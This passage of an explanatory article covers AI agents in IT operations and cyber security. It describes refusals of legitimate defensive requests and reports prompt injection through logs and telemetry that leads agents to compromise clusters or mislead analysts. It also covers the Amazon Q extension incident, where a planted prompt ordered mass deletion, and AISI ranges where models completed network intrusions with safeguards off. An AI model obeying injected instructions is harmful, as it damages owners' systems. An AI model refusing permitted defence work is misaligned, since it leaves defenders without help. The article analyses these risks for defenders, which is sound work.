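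Shah ran the test in April 2026 with a simple harness, not a commercial operations product. GPT-4o was already old by then, and newer models may resist attacks better. The large differences between models are still useful when choosing one for this job.

### Filters, permissions and false reports

The large cloud providers sell filters meant to detect prompt injection. In Shah's test, Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none. Amazon's didn't inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs. The filters did recognise the same texts when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. They seem to have learned to detect attacks in chat messages, and the log's timestamps and error codes were enough to make them miss the same attacks.

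Telling the agent to investigate without fixing anything worked much better, except with Llama. But the owner then has to make the repairs herself, and the agent still has permissions it could misuse. Shah recommends removing those permissions, having a person confirm every change, and checking each proposed command against fixed rules. These checks don't depend on anyone recognising the attack, and they resemble the pipeline suggested earlier for the mug shop.

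An attacker can still manipulate what an agent reports when the agent has read-only access. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studies AI analysts that read security logs but can't run commands. An attacker who has no credentials and can only send traffic to public services tries to make the analyst label an attack as harmless, leave it out of a summary or recommend doing nothing. If this works, the staff respond late or not at all. The mug shop's owner faces a similar risk if she makes repairs herself on the agent's advice, because an attacker who manipulates that advice can affect her system through the changes she makes.

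Another study tested attacks on agents that repair live services. As *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises it, crafted requests left misleading telemetry (logs and measurements), which led the agents to compromise their own clusters. The attacks failed when a program cleaned the telemetry according to its structure before the agents read it, and the agents' normal work did not suffer. This defence did better than the commercial filters, but the attackers may not have adapted to it. Shah cites earlier research in which attackers who did adapt got past all eight defences tested. Cleaning is also limited because a program can remove an instruction from a log entry but can't tell whether a well-formed entry describes the system accurately.

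### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025 an attacker put malicious instructions into the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. The attacker obtained the token and used it to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

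According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility said they had proposed a change to the repository on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. The release followed on 17 July. AWS published its bulletin on 23 July, after revoking the token and replacing the release.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the planted prompt told the assistant to delete local files, storage buckets, servers and user accounts. How much it could have destroyed across these layers of the stack depended on the rights each user had given the assistant. The deny rule suggested earlier for the mug shop would have protected its managed database and disks, but not its storage buckets, servers or accounts.

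AWS found that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running and that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment. That finding comes from AWS alone, though no victim appears in any of these reports. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that isn't the number who received the malicious version.

The attacker's typing error prevented the damage, so the case doesn't show whether any defence would have worked. The model might have refused to delete everything, or users might have declined the commands. A token with narrower permissions would have stopped the attack at the start, and also the deletion at PocketOS.

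Three months later, AWS faced a different weakness. Its *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that both assistants could run certain simple commands without asking the user, which malicious files could exploit. Harnesses often exempt commands that seem harmless to reduce approval fatigue, but attackers can try to exploit each exemption.

### Thirty-two steps through a company network

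An intruder who breaks into one server rarely finds anything valuable there. They usually need a credential from that server to reach the next machine, and several more steps to reach the database. Few people are expert in every step, so criminals often divide the work among specialists. A model that can configure networks, servers and databases encodes much of the knowledge needed to break into all of them.

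The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this on simulated company networks that it calls ranges. The best known is The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines in four subnets, according to AISI. An attack on it takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

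| Reported | Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
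| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The model completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added May results for a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs, up from three of ten. Chance alone could explain that rise. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had finished it before.

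A model can double its success rate on a long chain of steps by improving slightly at each one. If the steps are independent, as in the estimate for the shop's five layers, raising the chance of success at each step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent raises the chance of completing all 32 steps from three in ten to six in ten.

An attacker also needs far less reliability than an owner. A mug shop that works three times in ten is useless to its owner, but an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of getting in on each attempt has an 83 per cent chance of getting in at least once in five attempts. On a real network, however, each failed attempt might alert someone.

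AISI notes that the range The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. OpenAI and METR reported that OpenAI's agents also breached the systems of a real company, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July 2026 during a test of the agents' cyber abilities.

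### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), addresses some of these objections. It is a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The models started without any login to the research department's Windows systems and had to gain administrative control of them.

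Both Astra models succeeded in every run they could finish. An unrelated technical problem ended one run of GPT-6 Astra early, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

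The result has major limitations. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such tasks. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and a Windows feature that protects credentials was off for technical reasons. A router misconfiguration also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The runs therefore show what the models can do from inside a network but provide little evidence about whether they can get in from outside.

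For a business like the mug shop, Zero Energy's lack of cloud services may matter most. Zero Energy runs entirely on its own machines, which AISI calls unusual today. An attack on the shop would more likely pass through its AWS account, and the outcome can't be predicted from Zero Energy's controls or the models' success against them.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technical chief, warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That judgement seems fair, because the simulated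 network had no security team and few small firms have anyone watching theirs at night.

### The same skills in defence

The router mistake in Zero Energy is also an argument for using agents in defence. The range's builders overlooked it despite expert help, but the models were able to exploit it. An owner who has an agent examine her network may learn of such a mistake before an attacker does. One accidental example doesn't show how often this would work, and the owner would also need to know how many of the agent's warnings were false.

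Better numbers exist for flaws in software. The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair them, with the final in August 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 43, at about $152 per fix. In the semi-final a year earlier, the teams had found 37 per cent of the flaws. These are combined results, so a company that uses one of the systems should expect it to find fewer. The competition also tested program code rather than settings, and the mug shop's database was open because of a wrong setting in a correct program.

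A patch protects a system only once it is running on the live server. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours helps explain why. An agent could help a small firm meet that target by building the corrected version, testing it and preparing the release overnight. To install the release as well, the agent would need permission to change production, and it would also have to read security notices and package documentation written by outsiders, a combination that makes prompt injection dangerous. Leaving the installation to the deployment pipeline would be safer.

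It is less clear how much agents speed up the response to an intruder. The engineers Senja and colleagues interviewed said their diagnostic agent saved them time, but they were dealing with ordinary faults, and nobody was trying to mislead the agent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* proposes an agent that investigates when someone touches a decoy, a fake resource that no legitimate user needs. This reduces false alarms but means the agent mostly reads text from intruders. The system therefore allows only verified evidence in the agent's prompt and uses ordinary software, rather than the model, to check the prompt.

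AISI's ranges can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because nobody defends them. AISI plans to add active defences. A much better test would have one agent attack a service while another repairs it and customers continue to use it.

### Refusals of legitimate work

AI companies train their models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, but defenders often need to make the same requests. For example, the mug shop's owner has an agent try to connect to her order database from outside to check that it is private. An intruder looking for open databases would try the same thing.

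*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms. They most often refused requests to harden a system, analyse malware or assess vulnerabilities, which are among the most urgent tasks in a real attack. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working alone may have nobody to ask for help. A refusal halfway through a repair can leave a firewall only partly reconfigured.

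Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, blame rules that ban whole topics. Such rules stop defenders, yet attackers can get around them by disguising a request or splitting it into parts. They propose judging each request on five points, based on its technical content instead of the reason the user gives. For two requests from the mug shop, the judgement might look like this:

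| Point | Check whether our database accepts outside connections | Write a working break-in tool for a database flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | Small | Large |
| Harm it could cause | Low | High |
| Technical difficulty | Low | High |
| Benefit to defenders | High | Moderate, mainly for professional testers |
| How often legitimate users ask | Often | Rarely |

A company can then decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit. These two requests are easy to decide with the framework, but many operations tasks fall between them. For example, an owner might sensibly search every server for stored passwords as a precaution, but an intruder could run the same search as the next step in an attack, so the decision depends on who is asking.

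Refusals slow attackers down. AISI got its Zero Energy results with the safeguards off, while an attacker using the public version of a model has to get past them first. But this delay may not last, because anyone can run an open-weight model on their own computers and retrain it to refuse less. According to Help Net Security, Haigh expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. After that, strict refusals would mostly affect people who keep using commercial models, including defenders.

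AI companies could reduce this problem by having users prove that they control the system in question. Certificate issuers already do this by asking a website's owner to add a particular DNS record. An AI company could accept the same proof before its model runs security checks on the mug shop's servers. This would let the owner run the checks and stop most strangers from doing so, though not an intruder who had stolen her DNS credentials.
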